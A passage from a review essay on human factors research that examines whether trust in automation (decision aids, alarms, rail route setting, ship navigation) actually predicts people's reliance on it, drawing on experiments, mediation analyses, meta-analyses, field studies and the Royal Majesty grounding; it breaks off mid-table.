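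Participants' use of the automation did not closely follow their trust in it. If failures lower trust and lower trust reduces use, people should switch failing automation off and return to it as their trust recovers, but some participants left it on while it was failing. The pilots also used it more than the students did, although one might expect professionals responsible for passengers' safety to reject faulty automation sooner.

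The pilots may have used the automation out of habit rather than because they trusted it more. They had spent their careers in cockpits where using automation is normal. Participants could also have left the automation on while it was failing because their other task took all their attention, or because they wanted to see when it recovered. In each of these explanations, people use automation for reasons other than trust, which Riley's own model allows.

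Riley controlled the automation's failures, so their effect on use is fairly clear. He could not assign people to be pilots or students, and the two groups differ in age, training and experience of emergencies as well as in familiarity with automation. The comparison shows that two groups can use the same automation differently, but not that a difference in trust was the reason.

### Decision aids and explanations of their errors

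A decision aid leaves the final choice to the person. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma, and asked them whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. Across three studies, the researchers could examine how the aid's reliability affected the students' trust in it and how that trust affected their reliance on it.

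The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. This is good evidence that observed errors affect trust, and it shows how badly calibrated trust can become. For example, suppose a student is wrong on 20 slides in 100 and the aid on 10. She should usually prefer the aid's answer to her own. But if she notices its ten errors and compares it with a perfect aid, she may rely on her own judgement and make twice as many errors.

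The researchers also told some students why the aid might make mistakes. The aid looked for human-like forms, and the shading of a tree, for instance, can resemble one. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when the extra trust was not warranted.

This result is better evidence that trust affects reliance than a result from an experiment that varies only reliability. When an aid becomes less accurate, people have a practical reason to use it less, whatever their attitude to it. An explanation doesn't make an aid more accurate, so if people rely on the aid more after getting one, something about them must have changed. The higher trust ratings suggest that it was their trust.

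But the explanation could also have affected reliance directly. A student who knows that tree shadows fool the aid can check for shadows and accept its answer when there are none. She would then rely on the aid more because she knows when it is likely to be right, and her higher trust would be a by-product. Such knowledge would justify using an accurate aid selectively, but it accounts less well for extra reliance on an aid that did not merit it.

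Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, assumes there is no such direct effect. He calls any property or behaviour of a system that affects a user's trust an "assurance", and states that assurances cannot affect the user's behaviour directly. Experimenters cannot take this for granted, though it may be a useful principle for designers who want to leave users free to decide. Dzindolet's explanation is an assurance by Israelsen's definition, and experimenters need to test whether it worked only through trust.

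Explanations also don't always change what people do. Patton and colleagues had participants steer a ship among six others on a screen and identify the hostile one, which was either approaching the participant's ship or copying its movements. In earlier versions of the task, people without help had identified both the hostile ship and its behaviour about half the time, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. In the new experiment, an accurate but imperfect aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half of the participants also read an explanation of the choice.

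Participants often followed the aid and became faster and more accurate, but they still did less well than they could have. Giving them reasons for the aid's recommendations made little difference. This is consistent with Dzindolet's finding, which concerned explanations of why an aid errs. Such explanations may restore trust by helping participants excuse mistakes they have already seen, whereas a reason for one recommendation helps them judge that recommendation, if they have time to read it.

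### Compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence

An alarm informs its user both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, therefore distinguished two behaviours. Compliance is taking the action an alarm calls for when it sounds. Reliance, in the narrower sense used by alarm researchers, is assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent, and so not checking or taking precautions.

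Suppose a pump overheats 20 times a year and its alarm has an adjustable threshold. At a low threshold, the alarm catches all 20 cases but also sounds 80 times when the pump is fine. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate these false alarms causes the alarm to miss 12 of the 20 cases.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms when the pump is overheating | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms | 80 | 0 |
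| Cases of overheating without an alarm | 0 | 12 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 20% | 100% |
| Sensible response to an alarm | Check the temperature before stopping the pump | Stop the pump at once |
| Sensible response to silence | Get on with other work | Keep checking the temperature |

With the low threshold, the operator should show little compliance and a lot of narrow reliance. With the high threshold, she should do the opposite. If a researcher asks her to rate her trust in the alarm from 1 to 10, she might reasonably answer 5 in both cases, even though her behaviour would be very different.

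A single trust rating combines how far an operator believes the alarm when it sounds with how safe she feels when it doesn't, but each behaviour depends mainly on one of these. The rating could therefore correlate only weakly with behaviour even if trust strongly affects what people do. A better questionnaire would ask about the two separately.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that compliance and narrow reliance are not completely independent. Misses appeared to affect only narrow reliance, but false alarms reduced both, rather than compliance alone. The effect of false alarms on narrow reliance is surprising if people reason only from the alarm's record, because they have good grounds to relax while an alarm that sounds too readily is silent.

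One explanation is that false alarms damage an operator's overall opinion of the system. After repeatedly stopping work for an alarm and finding nothing wrong, she may stop believing anything the system indicates. This general attitude is close to what researchers mean by trust. But annoyance or the interruptions themselves might have the same effect, so researchers need to measure trust to tell these causes apart. Chancey and colleagues (2017) later measured it alongside both behaviours.

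Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A pump operator might therefore work for months with an alarm that misses real cases of overheating and still trust it, because her trust would depend on the errors she has noticed.

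Narrow reliance is also harder to observe than compliance. Researchers can record whether and how quickly an operator responds to an alarm, but while the alarm is silent they have to find out whether she is checking for herself. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) approached this problem by analysing where pilots looked while flying simulated drones. Eye movements can show that a pilot has begun to check the instruments herself, even if no fault occurs.

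### How single errors change trust

An experiment with only a few failures shows that errors affect trust but gives little detail about how trust grows or declines. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, by Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), followed trust through many successes and failures of a memory aid. Seventy-five participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, a task that made the pictures harder to remember.

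Participants then saw 40 pairs of pictures. In each pair they chose the one they thought they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid by marking a point on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the participant's group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

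The table shows how much trust changed from one rating to the next. It omits two combinations that hardly ever occurred, in which people rejected an aid that had agreed with them.

| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
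| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures changed trust about three times as much as successes did. Two comparisons show this most clearly, because only the aid's recommendation differed. When both of the participant's answers were wrong, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 4.2. When both answers were right, the changes were +1.2 and −3.7. Failures were rare in Lee and Moray's plant, so their large effect there might have come from surprise. In this experiment the aid was wrong on 12 of 40 trials, and failures still had the larger effect.

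The average gain in trust across the table is about 1.6 points and the average loss about 4.3. Trust would therefore stay level if the aid were right about 73 per cent of the time, since 0.73 × 1.6 is roughly equal to 0.27 × 4.3. It would fall slowly if the aid were right 70 per cent of the time and rise at 80 per cent. This rough estimate assumes that the combinations are equally common and that the changes do not depend on how high trust already is. The second assumption cannot hold near the ends of the scale.

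By the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group with 70 per cent reliability, 73.8 with 80 per cent and 81.6 with 90 per cent. The researchers predicted final trust from the aid's reliability and each participant's propensity to trust automation, measured beforehand with a questionnaire. The coefficients were 1.32 for reliability and 0.45 for propensity, so predicted trust was about 13 points higher when the aid was 10 percentage points more reliable, and about 4.5 points higher when a participant scored 10 points higher on propensity.

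The effect of reliability also depended on the questionnaire. After the experiment, participants completed versions of Jian's scale and of Muir and Moray's. The coefficients for reliability were 0.77 and 1.00 respectively. An increase in reliability from 70 to 90 per cent therefore corresponds to about 15 points on Jian's scale, 20 on Muir and Moray's and 26 on the single rating. Jian's items about deceit may explain why scores on that scale changed least, as they may in McGrath and colleagues' studies.

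The researchers set the aid's reliability themselves, so the results are strong evidence that reliability affects trust. Participants already differed in their propensity to trust, so any link between propensity and trust could reflect other characteristics, such as a habit of marking the upper end of every scale.

Reliability did not significantly affect the size of individual changes in trust. Yang and colleagues therefore infer that people end up trusting a less reliable aid less mainly because it fails more often, with each failure reducing trust by a similar amount. The results are consistent with this, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the changes were identical.

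They also report an outcome bias, meaning that people judged the same error more harshly when it led to a bad result. When participants' first answer was right and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. But there were only two pictures to choose from, so a participant whose final answer was wrong had switched to the aid's answer. Participants may have been more likely to switch on trials when their trust was already high, and high trust has further to fall. The difference could therefore come partly from their trust before the error, and not only from the error's consequences.

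A correct recommendation raised participants' trust more when they had been wrong themselves (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2). Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, because confidence is closely related to ability. Lee and Moray's model predicts use from the difference between the two. An operator's error could both lower her self-confidence and raise her trust in a machine that was right, so the difference would change by more than either rating alone.

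The paper analyses trust only as an outcome, but the experiment also recorded reliance. When the aid disagreed with a participant's first answer, her final answer showed whether she had followed the aid. A researcher could test whether trust affected this decision by using her trust rating after one pair of pictures to predict whether she would change her answer on the next pair, controlling for her confidence in her first answer to it.

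## Statistical tests of whether trust carries the effect of reliability to use

Suppose a dairy replaces its pump controllers with more reliable ones. Over the next few months, the operators rate their trust higher and leave the pumps on automatic for more of each shift. Greater trust may have led them to use the controllers more. Or they may have noticed that the new controllers made fewer mistakes, and this separately raised their trust ratings and gave them a practical reason to use automatic control. In that case, a manager could predict use without considering trust.

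In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker point out that most research in this field relates reliability to use, often without measuring trust. They argue that trust is worth adding only if it improves on predictions made from reliability alone. To do so, trust must depend on something besides reliability. If an operator's trust always matched her controller's reliability exactly, a researcher who knew the reliability would learn nothing by asking about her trust.

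Prior knowledge is one such influence. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which faults did not necessarily reduce trust among people who already knew about them. Two operators with equally faulty pumps might therefore trust them differently, and their trust ratings could help predict which operator will keep using automatic control. But Lewis and colleagues say that most of the support for influences other than performance consists of correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

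Some critics consider trust in automation an unfalsifiable "folk model". This criticism is fair where researchers infer trust from use, so a valid test has to measure reliability, trust and use separately.

### How mediation analysis divides an effect

With measures of reliability, trust and use, a researcher can split the effect of reliability on use into an indirect effect, which passes through trust, and a direct effect, which does not.

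In an invented example, half of a dairy's operators get a standard controller and half get a more reliable one. The better controller raises trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale and use by 15 percentage points. The researcher then compares operators who have the same controller, and finds that use is 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of trust. This gives two equations:

trust = constant + 2 × controller + error

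use = constant + 5 × controller + 5 × trust + error

The variable "Controller" is 1 for the better model and 0 for the standard one. The indirect effect, through trust, is 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. The total effect is 15 points, so the direct effect is 5. Researchers call this partial mediation. It would be full mediation if the direct effect were zero.

The researcher assigned the controllers at random but not the trust, so the 5 points of use per point of trust are only a correlation. Suppose that trust has no effect on use, and that the better controller increases use by 15 points because operators can see that it works better. Suppose also that some operators like machines, so they rate their trust 1 point higher than colleagues with the same controller and leave it on automatic 5 percentage points more of the time because they enjoy using it. If nothing else makes trust differ between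 operators, the analysis will produce the same two equations, and the researcher will wrongly attribute two thirds of the controller's effect to trust.

Errors in measuring trust usually distort the result in the other direction. If half of the variation in trust ratings among operators with the same controller is random error, use will be only 2.5 points higher for each additional point of rated trust, instead of 5. The indirect effect will then appear to be 5 points and the direct effect 10, even if trust actually carries 10 of the 15 points.

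### Tests with alarms

*The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015) measured trust halfway through the experiment, which avoided the problem of ratings that come after use. Forty-four participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signalling system that was right 90 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. For some participants its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses.

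Trust carried part of the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but none of its effect on how quickly they reacted. It did not carry any effect of error type on either behaviour. Trust was measured halfway through, so later behaviour could not have caused the ratings, but a general inclination to go along with machines might still have raised both trust and agreement.

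Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, used a similar task with 88 participants. Their experiment, printed in 2017, measured trust alongside both compliance and narrow reliance. Each participant again used a system at 90 and at 60 per cent reliability, with errors that were mainly false alarms or mainly misses. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. The trust questions covered Lee and See's three grounds for trust: performance, process (how the system works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for).

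| Type of error | Effect on compliance | Effect on narrow reliance | Role of trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | Yes | No | Carried the effect on compliance |
| Misses | No | Yes | Did not carry the effect on narrow reliance |

The researchers used a Bayesian analysis to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that trust mediates the effect of misses and that it does not. The data fit the second hypothesis better, which is stronger evidence against mediation than a failure to detect it would be.

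They had predicted this difference between the two types of error. In their view, trust affects behaviour only if the operator faces a noticeable choice and some risk. When an alarm sounds, a pump operator must decide whether to stop what she is doing, so her trust in it matters. Silence requires no decision, so if the alarm has missed several cases of overheating, she may check the temperature more often without considering how far she trusts the alarm. Chancey and Handley reject earlier researchers' proposal that compliance reflects trust in alarms and narrow reliance reflects a separate trust in silence.

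Their explanation is plausible, but the trust questions may also partly explain the result. If participants thought mainly of alarms when they rated the system, the ratings would reflect little of how safe they felt when it was silent. Poor awareness of misses is a less likely reason, because the misses did change participants' narrow reliance.

In the high-risk group, beliefs about the system's purpose carried the effect of false alarms on compliance, and beliefs about its process carried an effect on narrow reliance. Neither indirect effect was found in the low-risk group. This fits the definition of trust as an attitude that matters when a person has something to lose. But each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people, so the study could have missed a real indirect effect in the low-risk group.

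False alarms affected narrow reliance through beliefs about process but had no overall effect on it. False alarms make people doubt a system but also give them good reason to relax when it is silent, and these two effects may have cancelled out.

Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that false alarms first affected what participants thought of the system's performance. That opinion then affected the other grounds for trust, which in turn affected both compliance and narrow reliance.

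### Does trust add anything to perceived reliability?

If the chain starts with an opinion of performance, the trust questionnaire may have measured only how reliable participants thought the system was. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, measured perceived reliability separately from trust. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 participants ordered chemicals while checking containers of the finished product. A red light indicated that the contents were faulty, and participants decided whether to click a "repair" button without being able to inspect the contents themselves. The alarm was right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

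After practising on 100 containers, participants estimated how many alarms had been right and wrong. Just before a later block of the task, they separately rated their trust in the alarms, in the absence of an alarm, and in the system as a whole. The researchers compared perceived reliability and trust with responses in that block.

Wiczorek and Manzey found that trust did not mediate the effect of perceived reliability on the rate of response to alarms. Perceived reliability correlated at 0.65 with the response rate and at 0.30 with trust, and trust correlated at 0.35 with the response rate. With both predictors in the same equation, these correlations imply standardised coefficients of about 0.60 for perceived reliability and 0.17 for trust. The indirect effect through trust is therefore only about 0.05 (0.30 × 0.17), out of a total effect of 0.65.

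Unexpectedly, trust ratings were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time and higher for alarms that were right less often. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating predictability, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. Someone who trusts an alarm to be wrong should ignore it, so this kind of trust would not make her respond more. Wiczorek and Manzey also think that trust might matter more if people can compare alarms with other information and learn how the system works.

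The researchers conclude that participants responded to alarms more from rational consideration than from trust. Responses to the more reliable alarms fit this conclusion best. Participants gained 2 points for a right decision and lost 2 for a wrong one, so, leaving aside the time it took, repairing was worthwhile whenever an alarm was more likely right than wrong. They responded to over 90 per cent of the alarms that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. With the less reliable alarms, they responded about as often as they thought the alarms were right, which is not the best strategy. If an alarm is right 30 per cent of the time, repairing loses 0.8 points on average and ignoring it gains 0.8, so a participant should ignore every one.

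Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a 2009 study by Bustamante, which found little evidence that trust carried the effect of an alarm's characteristics to people's responses. Patton's dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, cites a 2020 study by Hussein and colleagues as evidence that trust does carry such an effect.

The two alarm experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chancey and Handley tested whether trust carries the effect of the actual false alarm rate on compliance, and their measure of trust included opinions of the system's performance. Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether trust explains anything more after accounting for perceived reliability. The results could both hold if people notice how often an alarm is right and respond accordingly. Trust would then have a role if the term includes that perception, but not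 as a separate attitude.

### A warning about software that had not changed

An experimenter can also change what people are told about a system without changing the system itself. Daly did this in his 2002 experiment, which Biros, Daly and Gunsch published as a journal article in 2004. Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets acted as weapons directors on a radar aircraft, sending simulated aircraft against an enemy. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks, or accept the software's recommendations.

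Half of the participants read a briefing that said an enemy had apparently attacked the recommendation software, and that its recommendations had become about 15 per cent less effective and reliable. In fact the software was the same for everyone, because the computers were not powerful enough to alter its information during the task. Daly also gave half of each group about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy resources to deal with.

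| Briefing | Task load | Average trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| Normal | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered trust by an average of 1.35 points and acceptance by 31 percentage points. The software had not changed, so participants could not have been reacting to extra errors. But the warning may have led them to expect more errors, which would give them a practical reason to check recommendations whatever their general attitude to the software.

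Across all 40 participants, trust and use correlated at 0.68. Some of this correlation arose because the briefing changed both. Daly's published averages and sums of squares imply that the correlation among people in the same condition was about 0.44.

Daly did not carry out a mediation analysis, but the same figures are enough for a rough one. Among people in the same condition, each extra point of trust went with about 9.4 percentage points more use. Multiplying this by the 1.35 points of lost trust gives an indirect effect of about 13 percentage points, out of a total effect of 31.

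This estimate is probably too high. Participants completed the final trust questionnaire after the task, and three of its seven trust questions asked how willing they had been to accept the software's recommendations in different situations. Daly measured use as the share of recommendations they had accepted, so the trust scores were to some extent also reports of use.

Daly mainly wanted to know whether task load changes the relationship between trust and use. Among participants who had read the warning, the busier group accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations, even though its trust was slightly lower. Riley's model predicts this result. Daly suggests that the busier participants lost track of the situation and fell back on the faster method.

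Task load made almost no difference to participants who had read the normal briefing, but the warning reduced acceptance by 41 percentage points under low load and by 22 under high load. Daly took this as evidence that load alters the effect of trust. He compared the four groups with one another, but his claim requires a test of the difference between the two reductions. His reported averages and errors give a p-value of about 0.055 for that difference, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants with the normal briefing also already accepted more than 80 per cent of recommendations, which left less room for load to increase their use.

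Three other experiments on workload, described in Patton's dissertation, gave inconsistent results. In one, trust and compliance were higher under heavier load, but reliance in the narrow sense was lower. In another, load affected neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less when load was heavier. In the third, both trust and looking at the automated task decreased under heavier load.

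### Liking the system

An operator's feelings about a machine might influence her use of it separately from her opinion of how well it works. Drzakowski (2005) had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and let them use an automatic screener. Students who trusted the screener more used it more, as did students who felt more positively towards it. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do the task well, had no significant effect on use, whereas self-confidence did in Lee and Moray's simulated plant.

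Feelings may also affect trust itself. In *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors*, Schwark and Rice ran two experiments on smoke detectors and found that both false alarms and misses affected trust almost entirely through feelings. This would explain why a few false alarms can damage trust more than their number seems to justify, since being woken at night for no reason annoys people as well as showing them that the detector makes errors.

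The same problem arises here as with the pump operators who like machines. People whose detector has just gone off over a piece of toast will rate it low on both likeability and trust, and the two ratings may reflect a single opinion. Researchers could better separate likeability from trust by using something unrelated, such as a film, to change people's mood before they use a system whose reliability stays the same.

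### What combining many studies shows

Some meta-analyses examine only what produces trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the same team's work on trust in robots (Hancock et al., 2011). Thirty studies supplied 164 pairwise effect sizes, which compare trust under two conditions, and 16 studies supplied 63 correlations. The pairwise effects are more informative about causes when they come from experiments that assigned the conditions. They are not 164 independent results, because each study supplied about five on average. Trust is the outcome throughout, so even large effects cannot show whether trust changes use.

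Patton's dissertation reviews the other link. It seems to contain an earlier version of the review that Patton and Wickens published in 2024. She searched for studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence by behaviour, and found 14 articles that bore on their general relationship. Her table lists 25 correlations between trust and use, compliance or reliance. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, so trust accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence. (Her discussion gives the average as 0.13.)

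Patton reports a standard deviation of 0.27 but no confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data. If the 25 correlations were independent, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.26. It is probably wider, since several correlations come from the same participants. The average may also be too high, since Patton notes that one paper gave the figure for a significant correlation and omitted a non-significant one.

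The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from only six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments, so its confidence interval is wide, from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another of their correlations, also based on six people, was −0.16. Their finding that operators used the automation they trusted is therefore much less certain than the 0.71 correlation suggests.

Imprecise measurement alone cannot explain the low average correlation. If random error made up 30 per cent of the variation in both trust and dependence, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.21.

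A more important reason may be that these correlations compare different people, so they provide little information about how an operator's use changes with her own trust. Three of the correlations, all between −0.17 and −0.23, come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 participants, although their later model successfully described changes in use over time. The most trusting operators may also have been the most self-confident.

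Patton found a stronger relationship between trust and monitoring. People who trusted automation more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31), and she suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But this average comes from only three correlations in two papers, one with 35 participants and one with six. Including a study in which people had to click to see more information reduces the average to −0.14.

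In McGrath and colleagues' studies, descriptions of good and bad systems changed trust by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, equivalent to correlations of about 0.60 to 0.78. Patton's average correlation between trust and dependence is 0.15. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much more strongly system characteristics affect trust than trust affects use, because McGrath and colleagues deliberately described very different systems, whereas Patton's figure reflects ordinary differences between people.

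Patton and Wickens made a fairer comparison by reviewing experiments that varied reliability and measured both trust and dependence. Higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. This ratio does not show how much of the effect passes through trust, because trust could carry all of it if each added point of trust raised dependence by half a point. However, a designer who judges an improvement by its effect on trust ratings will probably overestimate the change in use.

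Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment is an exception to this pattern. Their reported tests imply that the alarm's actual reliability accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation in response rates but only 21 per cent of the variation in trust. A designer relying on those trust ratings would have underestimated the change in behaviour.

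## Field observation and accident reports

Unlike most participants in experiments, railway signallers may have used the same automation for years, have to answer for delays, and must keep using the system whether or not they like it. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) gives several reasons why laboratory findings might not apply to them. Participants are usually novices, and some aspects of trust may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. The incentives are only a substitute for those of a real job. Many experiments also let people only turn automation on or off, while people at work can often overrule one decision and leave the rest to the automation.

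Field research makes it easier to find out what trained people do than why they do it, because researchers do not assign faults at random in a working system such as a railway.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

Balfe and her co-authors studied Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which had been used on parts of the British rail network for several decades. ARS uses the timetable to set each train's route and decides which train goes first when trains run late. It does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects ARS to send the wrong train through a junction first has to set the route manually before ARS does, or block ARS from acting on that section of track. Signallers can also turn ARS off entirely, but they rarely do.

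The researchers observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They happened to observe three of the men twice, which made 24 observations in total. Each observation ran from 4.30 to 6 p.m., and the observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds, giving 1,080 records per observation. In a test of the method, two observers agreed 80 per cent of the time.

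| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring, with no other activity | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening in route setting | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning, for example with the timetable | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating about current signalling | 8% | 0.4–21% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |

One centre also had level-crossing cameras, which took up between 3 and 9 per cent of its signallers' time. Signallers at the same workstation differed a great deal, even though they handled almost identical traffic.

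After the observation, each man rated his agreement with 19 statements on a five-point scale, covering matters such as the system's reliability, competence and predictability, and how well he understood it. Responses to the last statement, "I trust ARS", were neutral overall, and three men strongly disagreed. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, but they thought it performed badly when services were disrupted, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet the signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observations.

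The researchers looked at how often signallers intervened, because whether ARS was on or off varied too little to be of much use in studying trust. To allow for differences between workstations, they compared the three observations at each one and classed the signallers as low, medium or high on each activity. After excluding two observations with significant disruption and three repeats, they had 19 men to compare.

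Trust in ARS was higher among the eight men who intervened least than among the five who intervened most. The reported test implies a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.7. Leaving out the six men in the middle group also makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all 19.

The low-intervention group also responded more favourably to six other statements, including "I understand how ARS works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does". The groups did not differ on any of the three statements about competence. Men with a lot of quiet time were more likely to believe ARS was right when they were unsure of a decision. They were also more likely to find ARS easy to understand, though this difference is almost exactly at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

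Balfe and colleagues compared 19 statements across monitoring, intervention and quiet time, making 57 tests. If there were no real effects, about three tests would reach the significance threshold by chance. Nine did, seven of them for intervention. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although answers to similar statements tend to be correlated, and a larger study might well find significant results for different statements.

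### Why understanding mattered to the signallers

A signaller who knows how ARS treats late trains can predict what it will do at a junction and wait. If he can't predict it, he may set the route himself to be safe. As with Dzindolet's explanations of an aid's errors, understanding ARS could change what he does because he trusts it more, or simply because he knows when he doesn't need to intervene.

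The signallers filled in the questionnaire after the researchers had watched them work, so it is also possible that some of them had come to understand and trust ARS by letting it run.

Balfe and colleagues propose that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in such systems may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation. Their data do not support such a broad conclusion. All the signallers used the same system and largely agreed about when it was competent, so their opinions of its competence cannot explain why some intervene more than others. Similarly, if twenty operators run identical pumps that have not failed for years, reliability cannot explain differences in their trust, but they would all presumably lose trust in a pump that failed every day.

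The study conflicts more directly with laboratory findings on monitoring. Muir and Moray's operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, but the signallers who monitored most and least did not differ on any of the 19 statements. Monitoring is part of a signaller's job, and the longest any of them spent away from the workstation was just under three minutes. Trust may still have affected how closely they watched. In a pilot study, the researchers saw five levels of monitoring, from staring at one spot with a hand on the trackerball to leaning back with hands behind the head, but to keep the task manageable they recorded only whether the signaller was sitting up or sitting back.

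Ninety minutes is also a short sample of a signaller's work. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when trains were running smoothly, intervened much more on one day than on the other. If other signallers vary as much, some of those classed as high or low might have fallen into the opposite group on another day.

### Mill workers who doubted their screens

Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* describes how paper mill operators adjusted to computers that replaced a familiar way of working. Lee and See cite her for the claim that some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

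Zuboff studied three paper mills, a bank, an insurance company and other businesses, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of her book. Mill operators who had checked the pulp firsthand now had to monitor it on a computer. The work was cleaner and safer, but their years of hands-on experience suddenly seemed unnecessary.

*I wouldn't bank on IT*, a more critical review, describes what Zuboff called a "crisis of trust" at the pulp mills. Workers wondered what the symbols on their screens really meant and what pressing a button did. An engineer explained that a dash on the screen stood for a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. Some operators made do with closed-circuit television of the floors they used to walk.

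Operators could have these doubts even when the automation had not failed. An operator who has always judged pulp by looking at it may distrust an accurate reading because she has no way to check it. The observations from the mills, like the rail study, suggest that trust depends both on how often the automation is wrong and on whether people can connect what it displays with what is happening in the plant.

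The mills are often cited as an example of disuse, but they are one only if the rejected controllers would have done better than the operators. Distrust did not always lead to rejection. The Christian Science Monitor reports that computerisation left some workers dependent on a machine they didn't trust, while others learned to rely on it completely. Workers can reject a controller they distrust only if there is still another way to do the job and their manager lets them use it.

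Workers may also reject automation because of how they are managed. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* quotes Zuboff's description of a vicious circle in which managers limit workers' discretion and workers withdraw because they feel they have none. A worker who stops cooperating with a new controller for this reason may have no complaint about the controller itself.

Burton-Jones describes Zuboff's book as an ethnography, a detailed study of people in their own setting, and says she built its theory from what she observed. This method is a good way to find reasons for rejecting automation that an experimenter might not think of. It is less suited to estimating how many people act on each reason, or how much more they would use a controller if they trusted it.

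### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

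Soon after departure, the ship's GPS antenna cable separated at its connector, and the receiver switched from satellite positioning to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and heading. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship west.

The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so it kept steering by the false position.

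A further alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Because the GPS was now also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

Lee and See write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, but the times in the NTSB report indicate a longer period. According to an automatic log, the satellite position first failed at 12.52 on 9 June, returned briefly at 13.09, and failed for good within three minutes. The ship ran aground at 22.25 the next day, about 33 and a half hours after the first failure. The NTSB refers to "more than 34 hours", which fits the time between the ship leaving the pier at 12.03 and running aground. The 24-hour figure may come from the report's estimate of how far the wind-driven current could move the ship in a day.

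Drifting 17 miles in 33 hours means moving sideways at about half a knot, while the ship averaged nearly 19 knots. The officers could hardly have felt this, but they had several ways to discover it:

| Available check | What it could have revealed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
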